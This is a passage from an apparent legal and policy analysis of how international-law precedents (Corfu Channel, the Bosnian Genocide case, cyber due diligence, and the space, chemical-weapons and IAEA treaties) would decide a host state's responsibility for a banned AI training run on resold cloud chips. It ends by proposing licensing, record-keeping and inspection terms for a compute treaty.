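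In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), Albania denied laying the mines or knowing about them. The International Court of Justice gave little attention to the suggestion that Albania had laid them, because Albania had no navy and Britain offered no evidence. Britain relied more on a claim that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded aboard, but the Court found this too weak to support such a grave charge. It never established who laid the mines. Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them.

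The Court first found, in Albania's favour, that a state's control of its territory does not prove that it knew, or should have known, about an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But the state may have to give an explanation, and it cannot simply answer that it does not know what happened or who did it. It may have to describe, "up to a certain point", how it used its means of information and inquiry. The Court did not say where that point lies.

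A state's control of its territory also affects how an injured state can prove its case. The injured state often cannot get direct evidence, so the Court allowed it to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Britain had swept the channel against Albania's wishes, partly to secure the mines as evidence, and the Court held unanimously that this violated Albania's sovereignty.

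Albania's own behaviour counted heavily against it. It had kept a close watch on the strait, firing towards British cruisers in May 1946 and ordering its lookouts to report every movement. After the minesweepers found the mines, Albania complained to the United Nations about the British ships but not about whoever had mined its waters. Greece set up a commission of inquiry into the explosions, but Albania did not.

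The Court also investigated what the lookouts could have noticed. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. On a moonless night, naval experts sent a small, blacked-out motor ship past a monastery where Albania had a lookout post. They could hear it from 1,800 metres away and see it from up to about 1,900 metres.

The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. A lookout had reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion, and the Court held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, for failing to warn them. It later set compensation at about £844,000.

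The Court inferred that Albania actually knew. A government using the same reasoning against State A would have to show that officials could hardly have missed the training run, not just that they were careless.

### What a state should have learned

The Court accepted a lower standard of knowledge in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), the Bosnian Genocide case. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The Court did not attribute the killings to Serbia, but it still had to decide whether Serbia had been complicit in genocide or had failed to prevent it.

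Complicity required proof that the Serbian authorities knew about the plan, and the Court was not satisfied that they did. The duty to prevent genocide, however, began as soon as a state learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. According to Law Times, a Canadian legal newspaper, the Court found that Serbia could not clearly foresee the massacre, but that the hatred between Bosnian Serbs and Muslims should have alerted it to the possibility. Serbia breached its duty because it had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did not show that it had used that influence.

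If the same test applied to compute, it would be enough that State A had reason to see a serious risk that a tenant was training a banned model, even if it did not know that this was happening. Power readings that showed 15,000 chips working as one cluster for weeks, for example, would give it such a reason.

The judgment is only a partial precedent, however. The duty came from the Genocide Convention, and the Court said it was not setting a rule for every treaty that requires states to prevent something. It found a breach only because Serbia had manifestly failed to do what it could. It awarded Bosnia no money, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian efforts would have stopped the killing.

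### A state that cannot act

Sometimes a government has a good idea of what is happening but cannot stop it. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the International Court of Justice considered Uganda's complaint that Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had tolerated rebels who attacked Uganda from Zairean territory. Uganda itself argued that the rebels could operate freely because Zaire's government was almost absent from the border region. The Court found that neither country had been able to stop the rebels, and that Zaire's failure to act did not amount to tolerating them.

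Judge Kooijmans thought this was too generous (*Separate Opinion of Judge Kooijmans*, 2005). He argued that a state with a duty of vigilance has to show what efforts it made and what difficulties it met. The Congo had shown that its government was largely absent during the civil war, from October 1996 to May 1997, but had not tried to account for the preceding years. He added that mountainous terrain could explain why a government's efforts had failed, but could never justify making no effort.

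Kooijmans was in the minority on this claim, but his approach fits better with the duty to explain in *Corfu Channel*, because the state knows what it tried to do and the injured state usually doesn't. In any case, State A could hardly compare itself with Zaire, since a government that grants a campus its permits and taxes its operator can also send an official to ask questions.

### Knowledge of what happens on private networks

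A state has constructive knowledge of something when the law treats it as knowing because it should have found out. The best-known attempt to apply this idea to privately owned computers is the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law on cyber operations by an international group of experts, whose second edition appeared in 2017. *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) quotes the manual's rule that states must exercise due diligence in not allowing their territory to be used for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them.

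The *Tallinn Manual* counts constructive knowledge as well as actual knowledge. But Sukumar (2022) points out in *'Responsibility to Detect?'* that even lawyers who accept the rule tend to think it requires states only to stop harmful operations, not to prevent them or monitor networks for them.

A state with no general duty to monitor can still be blamed for missing what it should have known, if constructive knowledge depends on warning signs. A government doesn't have to watch every customer, but it can't ignore a credible report or a pattern it has seen before. Sukumar gives intelligence reports and past incidents as examples of evidence that a state should have known. He also cites the legal scholar François Delerue, who thinks the injured state would face a very high standard of proof.

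A state that has received a complaint has been warned. According to UNIDIR, a UN expert group said in 2021 that states should act once they are aware of a wrongful cyber operation or have been notified of it in good faith. Austria's published position, which CCDCOE reproduces, gives the example of a state that traces a ransomware attack to another state's territory and notifies that state's government. The government rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. Austria considers that refusal a breach, even if the government had no part in the attack.

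This suggests judging State A's ignorance before the complaint separately from its ignorance afterward. Before the complaint, State A may have had no reason to ask what the reseller's customers were doing. Once a credible complaint arrives, State A can still say "we did not know" to explain why it did not act earlier, but not to excuse failing to find out.

### Whether better tools raise the standard

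Sukumar argues that states will have to know more as detection improves. Under the International Law Commission's commentary on its 2001 articles about transboundary harm, due diligence includes keeping up with technology. Newer security systems, such as the EU-supported pilot project ASTRID that Sukumar describes, can collect activity logs from many parts of a network and use machine learning to find unusual behaviour. A government could require every operator to use such a system, or arrange for private systems to alert its national incident team automatically. Once a government could do this at a reasonable cost, it would find it harder to claim that it had no means of knowing. Oyarzábal similarly told the Commission in July 2026 that technological capability raises the objective threshold of what a state should know.

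For AI compute, the comparable tools are power meters and software that recognises training. State A could reasonably be expected to know how many chips a site has and whether thousands of them form one cluster, since it need only require the provider to report its own records. Software that recognises training is less dependable. When training is rare, most of its alarms could be false, so it would be unfair to say State A "knew" about a training run each time the software flagged one.

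A more basic objection is that tying duties to knowledge rewards states that don't monitor. A government that installs a detection system may have to act on every serious warning, and it can avoid the warnings by not installing one. Canada's published position lends this objection some support. Canada would probably not expect a state with limited technical capabilities to respond to a cyber operation it had failed to detect, and a government could treat that as a reason to keep its capabilities limited.

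Austria's approach leaves less room for a state to plead ignorance. Austria would judge a state by what an average "good government" would do in the same situation, and expects every state to have a minimum of technical infrastructure. A state then gains nothing by refusing to install a tool that most others use. The weakness is that some states have to adopt a tool before others, and until it is common, a state's failure to use it proves little. A treaty could remove the advantage of remaining ignorant by requiring every party to use the same tools from the same date.

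Sukumar also acknowledges that attackers could corrupt the data a detection system learns from, and that repressive governments could use due diligence as a pretext for inspecting private networks. The surveillance objection is weaker for a meter that records a cluster's total power use than for a system that reads customers' messages, but it would apply fully if State A demanded prompts or training data.

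### What *Corfu Channel* means for the resold chips

The facts that persuaded the Court in 1949 have fairly close equivalents on State A's campus.

| Evidence about Albania | Comparable evidence about State A |
|---|---|
| Lookouts had orders to report every movement in the strait | Officials received the campus's power and network readings |
| A night-time test showed that lookouts would have noticed the minelaying | A test run on the same 15,000 chips is obvious in those readings |
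| Albania protested about the British ships but not about the mines | State A denounces the accusation but says nothing about the reseller |
| Albania opened no inquiry | State A never asks the reseller who its customers were |

If all four were present, an adjudicator would have good grounds to infer that State A knew. The claimant would probably find the first hardest to prove. Albania's lookouts worked for the state, so what they saw was the state's knowledge. On State A's campus, the readings normally go to a private provider, and neither the provider's knowledge nor its conduct is automatically the state's. The claimant would therefore usually have to argue that State A should have known, and would need a rule that accepts constructive knowledge.

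### Four replies

After the complaint, State A asks the provider and the reseller what the chips were doing, and then has to answer the other party. An adjudicator would have to decide separately whether State A met its own duties and whether a banned training run took place. State A's answer can be strong evidence on one question but almost none on the other.

#### "No records exist"

Missing records are weak evidence that anyone trained a banned model. State A's law may never have required the reseller to keep them, or the retention period may have ended. But if the records disappeared after the complaint arrived, an adjudicator could reasonably infer that they contained something damaging, and would want to know whether the company or the government had destroyed them.

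Without a treaty, the other party could argue that any careful government would have required basic records for a cluster of this size. That argument will get stronger as more countries adopt such requirements, but few have them today. The other party would also need to point to harm or a risk of harm, as customary law generally requires.

A treaty that required the records would change the result. Missing records would then be a breach even without proof of a training run, and State A would have to prove that it had tried to comply. The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in 2010 in the case of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had arrested and expelled. Guinea could hardly prove that officials had never told Diallo the reasons for his arrest, but the Court reasoned that a public authority can generally produce documents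 to show that it followed proper procedures. State A would be more believable if it had disclosed the gap in its records before anyone complained, as South Korea did when it reported past nuclear experiments in 2004.

#### "The company refused"

A refusal may suggest that the company has something to hide, but honest companies also refuse, to protect trade secrets or keep promises to customers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of companies with nothing to hide would refuse, compared with 90% of those that had hosted a banned run. A refusal would then triple the odds of a banned run. An adjudicator who had put the probability at 1% would raise it to about 3%. If other evidence, such as a single closely linked cluster, had already raised it to 20%, the refusal would raise it to about 43%. This example shows why the Court gave special weight to a series of facts that all pointed the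 same way.

Whether the refusal supports State A's defence depends on what State A did next. If the provider on State A's territory refused, State A could fine it, search its offices or suspend its permit, so an adjudicator should be sceptical of a government that merely passed on the refusal. If a reseller abroad refused, State A could not search its offices, but it could ask the reseller's government for help and forbid the provider from supplying more computing time until the reseller answered. On Kooijmans's reasoning, State A would have a reasonable defence if it had tried these measures and failed, and a poor one if it had only sent a single letter.

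Under a treaty, these efforts would matter only if State A had promised to take appropriate measures rather than to give a complete account. The adjudicator would then also ask why State A had let the reseller start work without a contract requiring it to disclose its records.

#### "We know who the customers were, but not what they ran"

This reply is much better evidence of a proper inquiry, and it can settle the matter if the customers were small. If the records show 300 unrelated customers with 50 chips each, none could have reached the draft treaty's training limit on its own within the quarter. An adjudicator could then dismiss the complaint unless there was evidence that some of the customers were working together.

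If one customer had 12,000 of the 15,000 chips, the adjudicator could not infer that State A knew what the customer was running, because providers normally don't have that information. But it could expect State A to question the customer, check the answers against the provider's power and network records, and ask the customer's home government for help. If State A did none of this after learning the customer's name, it would have ignored an obvious lead.

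If the treaty required only customer identities, State A would have complied, and any remaining uncertainty would result from a flaw in the treaty. If the treaty also required workload records, State A would be in breach, though an adjudicator might still treat the breach as less serious if telemetry showed that the chips had run in small, separate groups all quarter.

#### "We have the records, but they are secret"

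State A has moved from claiming ignorance to refusing to disclose what it knows. Past cases have treated such refusals more leniently than one might expect. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain cited secrecy and refused to give the Court certain naval orders. The Court declined to infer that the orders showed a hostile purpose, because it could judge the voyage from the ships' actions.

In the Bosnian Genocide case, Serbia produced minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with sections blacked out. The Court did not order Serbia to produce full copies, although it noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court could draw its own conclusions. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh argued in his dissent that the Court should have demanded the full documents, or at least made it easier for Bosnia to prove its case by inference.

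His objection is even stronger for compute, because a training run may leave no evidence outside the records that State A is withholding, whereas the British ships sailed in full view of the coast. A fair adjudicator could begin by offering to have an independent expert examine the files in State A and report only whether any run had exceeded the limit. If State A accepted, the secrecy would be harmless. If it rejected every such arrangement, the adjudicator could infer that the records would probably not help its case, but a refusal alone would be weak evidence of a banned run.

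A treaty could settle in advance who may inspect the records and what inspectors may report. State A could then rely on secrecy only where the treaty allowed it. It would breach the treaty by refusing an inspection it had agreed to, even if the records showed no wrongdoing.

### Whether poorer states should have a lighter duty

Judge Zoričić, who dissented in *Corfu Channel*, pointed out that Albania had a new government with no experience of international practice, so he thought it was difficult to infer anything from its behavior. Inexperience could have explained the silence that the majority found suspicious.

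Many governments accept some version of this argument. The African Union says that what a state should have known about a cyber operation depends partly on that state's technical and institutional capabilities and financial resources. Oyarzábal would also take each state's ability into account, but without making the standard entirely relative. He suggests that international cooperation could help states that cannot meet their duties alone. Sukumar notes that developing countries may be unable to get detection tools because of cost or export controls. It would be unjust to blame a government for lacking equipment that other parties to the agreement had refused to sell it.

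The case against a lighter duty is that a dangerous model is just as dangerous wherever someone trains it. Tenants can rent chips in whichever country checks them least, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber had the same worry about mining companies. Kooijmans wrote that commitments by governments unable to carry them out are "unworthy of reliance from the very start". A government that knows it cannot question a cloud provider should say so before it signs, so that the other parties can offer help or ask for different terms.

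Data centers are unusual because even a poor country's large sites have rich owners or customers. At the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, about $31,000 per H100, the reseller's 15,000 chips would have cost roughly $470 million. The host government could make the operator pay for meters, record-keeping and an independent auditor as a condition of its permit. Poverty is therefore a weak excuse for having no chip register or customer names, but a much better one for failing to interpret telemetry, which takes specialists that even rich governments struggle to hire.

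A treaty could require every party to keep the same basic records and let poorer states send theirs to a shared technical body for analysis. If a poorer host state had collected the records and asked for that help, "we did not know" would be a good answer to a complaint, even if the analysis was not finished.

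## Treaty terms that reach private companies

Private companies launch satellites, make dangerous chemicals and carry out nuclear research, and treaties in all three fields limit how far governments can excuse themselves by saying that a company acted on its own. The wording of those treaties, and what happened when governments applied them, suggest what a compute agreement could require of State A.

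### Space: the government answers for the company

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty goes furthest in making governments responsible for private companies. Under Article VI, each government bears international responsibility for its country's activities in space, including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision" from the "appropriate" state. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted only governments to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for companies.

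A government can't answer a complaint about a satellite by saying that a company owns it. In December 2021 China told the UN Secretary-General that its space station had twice had to avoid satellites owned by the American company SpaceX, and pointed out that states are responsible for their companies in space. The United States replied that the satellites had not come dangerously close. Under the ordinary rules on attribution, China would first have had to connect the US government to the satellites' movements.

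Lawyers disagree about whether Article VI treats a company's conduct as the state's own or only requires the state to ensure that the company complies with the treaty. State A would lose its best defence under either reading.

The treaty does not define the "appropriate" state, which causes problems when several countries are involved. In December 2017 the US communications regulator refused to license four tiny satellites built by Swarm, a Californian start-up, because they would be hard to track. A month later they went into orbit on an Indian rocket, and Swarm eventually agreed to pay a $900,000 penalty. An AI developer could get around a refusal at home even more easily, because it can rent chips abroad without shipping anything.

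Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes several states liable for damage caused by a space object: the one that launches it, the one that procures the launch, and the one whose territory or facility is used. A compute treaty could copy this by holding both the state that hosts the chips and the tenant's home state responsible for a banned training run. Each state would then have a reason to check on the other.

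A compute version of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty could make each party responsible for AI training on chips in its territory, whoever carries it out, and require it to authorise and supervise any training above a set size. Scher and colleagues would require approval for training runs above 10^22 operations, which is a form of authorisation. Supervision is harder for AI training than for space activity, because rocket launches are few, noisy and take months to prepare, whereas a cloud tenant in another country can start a training run by typing a command.

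The Outer Space Treaty also produces few records. Article XI asks governments to report on their space activities only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". Under a similar treaty, State A would be responsible for the reseller's 15,000 chips but would have no more information about what they had computed.

### Chemicals: the government collects the records

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies to private companies through their governments. Some ingredients of chemical weapons also go into inks, pesticides and plastics, so companies make and trade them legally. The convention's 193 parties must find out who handles these chemicals and report this to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to check the reports.

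Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to adopt "the necessary measures" to ensure that toxic chemicals on its territory serve only permitted purposes. Under Article VII, the state must pass criminal laws that bind people and companies, and set up a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The authority gathers figures from companies and sends the OPCW a declaration every year.

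The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into schedules according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A plant that handles only a small amount of a common chemical has no obligations. Plants that handle more must declare their activity, and those above a higher threshold are also subject to inspection.

| Chemicals | The state declares a plant above | Routine inspections start above |
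|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: nerve agents and others with few peaceful uses | Almost any amount, though laboratories making under 100 grams a year for research or medicine are exempt | The same amount |
| Schedule 2: the most tightly controlled entry | 1 kilogram a year | 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: ingredients for weapons | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
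| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires states to declare what Schedule 2 chemicals were for, which makes it the nearest precedent for declaring how private companies used their compute. If a plant consumed the chemical itself, the state specifies the type of product. If the plant sold it within the country, the state specifies whether the buyer was another manufacturer, a trader or someone else, and gives the type of final product only "if possible". A declaration of a sale to a trader can therefore omit the final product. Under a compute treaty with the same wording, State A could declare 15,000 chips as "sold to a reseller" and fully comply.

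#### How well it works

More than 25 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, some governments still lack the laws it requires. OPCW (2025) figures show that 130 parties have legislation covering all the basic measures, 36 have legislation covering some of them, and 27 have none or have not reported any. A compute treaty that only required governments to legislate could have a similar result. It might work better to withhold something, such as new chips, from each government until it passes the required law.

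Inspections do take place, but infrequently. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 5,502 declarable industrial facilities, of which 5,072 were open to inspection. Inspectors made 200 visits that year. At that rate, they would visit the average Schedule 2 site about every five and a half years. Most inspectable facilities are ordinary chemical plants outside the schedules, and inspectors would visit the average one every 32 years.

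Inspectors were not uncertain about compliance after any visit in 2024, although 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention. They recommended adding information to the declarations after 108 of the 200 visits. Three visits were to plants that inspectors had no right to inspect, because of mistakes in the declarations. Government paperwork about private industry seems to contain a lot of errors even when nobody is hiding anything. Some of it also arrives late. Only 76 of the 102 states that declared their past activities met the deadline.

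Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, and it has not returned to that number. The UK government called for restoring it in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

#### When two governments report the same shipment

The convention has an automatic cross-check, because the exporting and importing states both declare each chemical they trade. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains that a mismatch can arise when only one state declares a shipment, or when both declare it but their amounts differ by more than the threshold for that chemical.

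| Year of trade | Transfers above the threshold | Transfers with a mismatch | Share | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 829 | 546 | 66% | 83 |
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

About two in three transfers above the threshold fail the check, and the share has not fallen. The OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) gives some ordinary causes. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January appears under different years in the two declarations. A late declaration leaves the other side's entry unmatched. The two governments may also use different registry numbers for the same chemical or apply the convention differently in their own law. Britain, for example, applies no minimum amount to its national totals for Schedules 2 and 3, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons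 Act* (2025), so it can report small trades that its partner leaves out.

If an agreement asks both the host of the chips and the tenant's home state to declare the same job, their declarations could disagree for innocent reasons. A training run might cross the end of a quarter, or one party might count chips by their 16-bit speed and the other by their 8-bit speed. If 70% of jobs failed to match, a verifier could hardly treat a mismatch as suspicious.

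The OPCW's remedies for mismatches are worth copying from the start. It worked with the World Customs Organization to give the 33 most traded chemicals their own customs codes. It also gives each mismatch a reference number, so two governments can discuss it without mentioning classified details. For compute, the host state could issue a number when a job starts, and every later bill, report and declaration would carry it. The number would show which two entries belong together. Some errors would remain, since mismatches in chemical declarations are still common even though the customs codes took effect in 2017.

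#### Ten days to reply

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets a state that doubts another's compliance ask it for an explanation. The other state must reply within ten days with enough information to resolve the doubt, and explain how the information resolves it. Saying only that it did not know would not meet that standard, though the state could add what it had since found out.

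If the reply is inadequate, the first state can ask the OPCW's Executive Council to obtain a better one, with help from a group of experts. It can also demand a challenge inspection of any place on the other state's territory, declared or not. The Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state has a right and a duty to make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate its compliance. No government had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

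Ten days is too short for a government that must first look up the law. The United States passes the deadline on to companies. A company must give the Commerce Department any relevant information within five working days of a written request, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. State A could set the same deadline in its licence for the campus. The provider could easily produce its bills and a list of tenants in that time. A reseller abroad would already need to be under contract to answer, and a full analysis of telemetry would take longer, so a compute treaty should probably require the basic records in ten days and allow perhaps 60 for the rest.

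### Nuclear research the state does not fund

Negotiators can also give governments a lighter duty for private work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret programme alongside its declared one. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, a model agreement approved in 1997 that gives the agency more information and access.

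Article 2 of the protocol covers research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, such as work on enrichment equipment. Under Article 2.a, a state must declare this research if the government funds, specifically authorises or controls it, or if someone does it on the government's behalf. Article 2.b covers research that the government has no part in, but only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain nuclear waste. For this research, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information.

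The split between state-funded and private laboratories is sensible, since a ministry knows which laboratories it pays but may not know about private ones. A state would comply with Article 2.b if it surveyed its companies and missed one, but not if it never asked. Governments can still bind companies tightly under domestic law. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) contains a set of Commerce Department rules for carrying out the protocol.

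For compute, the same wording would apply the stricter duty to a small part of the industry and the lighter one to nearly everything else. Under wording like Article 2.a, a grant to the operator of State A's campus could oblige State A to declare the work the grant paid for, even though the grant doesn't make the tenants' work the state's conduct. Drafters would have to say whether cheap land or a tax break counts as funding. If it does, most large data centers would come under the stricter duty.

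Under the basic safeguards agreement, a state must account for its uranium and plutonium whoever owns them. The concession in Article 2.b doesn't extend to nuclear material itself. South Korea's government faced the consequences of this rule in 2004.

#### South Korea's undeclared experiments

South Korea's Additional Protocol came into force in February 2004. When the government submitted its first declaration that August, it told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. The government said it had learned of this only in June. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the scientists started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium and produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. This uranium was enriched to 10.2% on average, and some of it to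 77%.

The amounts were tiny. Dawn's *South Korea made near bomb grade uranium* says the core of a weapon takes 15 to 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or about seven to ten of plutonium. The investigation also found that South Korean scientists had made about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal in the 1980s without reporting it. In 1982 others had dissolved irradiated fuel containing about 0.7 grams of plutonium and tried to separate the plutonium. South Korea said its government had neither known about nor authorised any of these experiments.

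That excuse was hard to accept in full, because the state funded KAERI. The institute's president had authorised the laser experiments, and about 14 of its scientists took part. The Irish Times' *South Korea made close to bomb-grade uranium* describes the president as a senior government scientist. The government had also refused IAEA requests to visit the laser laboratory in December 2002 and April 2003, saying the programme used no nuclear material. If it had let the inspectors in, it might have learned the truth roughly 18 months earlier.

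South Korea's science ministry may really not have known about the uranium experiment. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) did not tell the ministry about it until late June 2004. But as the Nautilus Institute points out, the ministry breached the safeguards agreement because it didn't know about the work and so hadn't reported it. Not knowing was no defence, because South Korea had promised a complete account of its nuclear material.

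The IAEA found several failures to report material and facilities between 1982 and 2000, and called them a matter of serious concern. It found that the quantities were not significant, saw no sign that the experiments had continued, and said South Korea was now cooperating actively. The agency's Board of Governors agreed on 26 November. In a conclusion published by the IAEA (2004), the Board's chair welcomed South Korea's corrective actions and encouraged further ones. The Board did not refer the case to the UN Security Council.

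Critics thought this too lenient. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) compared South Korea with Iran, which had used 8 kilograms of natural uranium in similar work and faced an open-ended investigation. The comparison omits that Iran had also been building a large enrichment plant without telling the agency. Still, the safeguards agreement did not specify how much credit the Board should give for a confession, so the Board's decision was bound to look as if it depended on South Korea's alliances.

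State A could be in much the same position. If it promised a complete register of chips and a state-funded university had an unregistered cluster, State A would be in breach whether or not the ministry knew. But other governments would probably react mildly if State A was the one to report the cluster, let inspectors in and showed that it was small.

### What the AI proposals ask of companies

The chemical and nuclear treaties have influenced AI proposals for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on both to draft a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Later proposals differ in which companies they would reach.

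Baker and colleagues want declarations from users of compute as well as owners, so a tenant would have to describe its own work. This is better than asking an operator that can't see it. One layer of their scheme relies on staff, including through whistleblower programmes. An engineer at the reseller's largest customer may know exactly what the chips are training when the provider, the reseller and both governments don't. A treaty could require every party to protect such people from dismissal and prosecution, and to let them report to the international inspectors as well as to their own government.

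*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty requiring audits of the models, security and governance of developers above a compute threshold. Such a treaty would apply directly to a cloud tenant, but only once somebody had identified the tenant as a large developer.

Scher and colleagues call their own thresholds guesses that need more study. They suggest that such details could stay out of the main treaty, as with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left inspection details to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. Separate agreements would suit rules for private operators, because licensing and secrecy laws differ from country to country and chips change quickly. But the main treaty should set each government's responsibility for its tenants. If governments could negotiate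 this individually, developers would rent compute in the countries that had accepted the least responsibility.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a draft treaty with blunter wording. Each party would "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction, and would not "permit" activities that materially advance towards it. State A would plainly have to ban the work by private companies as well as its own agencies. It is less clear that State A would be in breach if a company secretly broke the ban. The International Court of Justice read "prevent" in the Genocide Convention as an obligation to do everything reasonably possible, although the word sounds like a promise of a result. Drafters who want a guarantee should say that a party is responsible for a banned training run on its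 territory even if it took all reasonable precautions.

Few governments would sign a treaty that made them responsible for what private firms and foreign cloud tenants do on every AI cluster in their territory. They might accept that responsibility for very large clusters, because the state can easily find out what happens there.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report with authors from more than 20 institutions, gives a fairly optimistic assessment of verifying some kinds of agreement. According to its summary, research and changes in state policy now could make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. Licences and record-keeping rules are good candidates for such policy changes, because a government can introduce them by itself and would have some use for them even without a treaty.

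### Terms that would help State A

#### Licences for large sites

If State A's campus needed a licence to operate, the conditions could include meters on the power supply, a current list of tenants, and a five-day deadline for answering official questions. An operator that refused could lose the right to run the site, which is a much bigger threat than a fine.

The thresholds could follow the model of the chemical convention, where routine inspections for Schedule 2 chemicals start at ten times the amount that a state must declare. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires registration of clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, so at the same ratio, licences and inspections would start at about 160. That is close to the 130 or so H100s that could reach the draft's 10^24 limit within three months at peak speed. Universities and small firms would have to register their machines but could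 mostly avoid licences and inspections.

The developer that leases 60,000 chips should have its own licence. A tenant that leases a whole site controls the machines, so licensing only the site's operator would put the duty on the company that knows least about the work. Companies can stay under any threshold by dividing a project, so State A would have to treat sites with the same owner or a shared network as one.

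#### Records that outlast the job

The IAEA detected the plutonium experiment because it left physical traces. In 1997, about 15 years after the work took place, its inspectors found two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium at a research reactor in Seoul. Computing leaves no such traces, so once a tenant has wiped its rented machines and left, an inspector could take them apart without finding out what the tenant had trained on them.

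Even in South Korea, missing records limited what inspectors could establish. No operating records of the plutonium experiment remained, and South Korea had dismantled the uranium metal laboratories in 1994, so the IAEA couldn't confirm how much metal they had made. With compute, inspectors have nothing else to examine, so a treaty has to specify which records companies must keep and for how long.

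Inspectors would rely mainly on two sets of records. The provider would keep customer files, bills, power readings, and records of how the chips are connected. The tenant would keep checkpoints and logs from any training run above the threshold, and give inspectors hashes of them as they are created. Five years is a reasonable retention period, extended automatically while a complaint is open. Storing every checkpoint of a large model for that long would be expensive, so the treaty could let tenants keep only a random sample that inspectors choose in advance.

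#### Duties that follow the chips to resellers

State A can require providers to pass its duties on to resellers by contract, as the 2024 US proposal did for identity checks. A reseller would also have to keep its customers' records, answer questions within five working days and impose the same terms on anyone it sells to. Contracts are much less useful once the reseller has closed down or switched suppliers.

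A treaty can also bind the reseller's home government. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to give each other legal help and to apply their criminal law to their own citizens' conduct abroad. The criminal law duty covers people ("natural persons") but not companies. This gap matters little for chemicals, because the plant and its managers are usually in the same country. In cloud computing, the reseller, its customers and the chips may be in three countries, so a compute treaty would need to extend the duty to companies. State A could then ask the reseller's government for the customer list, and that government would breach the treaty if it did nothing.

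#### Inspectors on the premises

International inspectors have no authority of their own to enter a private building. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges the state to give them access, and the state then needs a law that requires the owner to admit them. At Schedule 2 plants, inspectors can examine the declared plant, take samples and see records relevant to the declaration. Access to the rest of the site is more restricted. The OPCW schedules inspections unpredictably, but it can inspect a Schedule 2 site no more than twice a year.

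Two visits a year would be nearly useless at a big data center, which could finish a large training run in days. Inspectors would need continuous readings from sealed meters, and short-notice visits to check that the meters were still measuring the right machines. On State A's campus, they could count chips, trace cables and choose jobs to re-run.

Inspectors would also need access to the tenant's offices, because the training code and logs may never have been in State A. The treaty therefore has to require a second government to admit them.

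#### Credit for reporting a gap

Governments will hide mistakes if admitting one brings the same penalty as being caught. The treaty could therefore treat a gap as an error to correct rather than a breach if the state reports it before anyone asks, explains how it happened, lets inspectors in and fixes it within, for example, 90 days. A written rule would also help the treaty body avoid accusations of favouritism like those that followed the South Korean decision.

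Under this rule, South Korea would have received only partial credit. It disclosed the laser experiments itself, though only after turning inspectors away. It admitted the plutonium experiment after the IAEA found particles and asked about them, which should earn only a lighter response for cooperating. Syria shows why timing has to count. It amended its chemical weapons declaration 20 times as investigators questioned it, adding a production plant and four research centers, and the OPCW still judged the declaration inaccurate and incomplete in 2024.

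The protection for states that report their own failures should cover missing records and unregistered machines, but not a banned training run. Otherwise a government could let a run finish, report it and keep the model. The protection also shouldn't cover repeated reports of the same gap, because a state that reports every quarter that it can't explain a reseller's chips is no longer trying to find out.

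### Trade secrets, surveillance and cost

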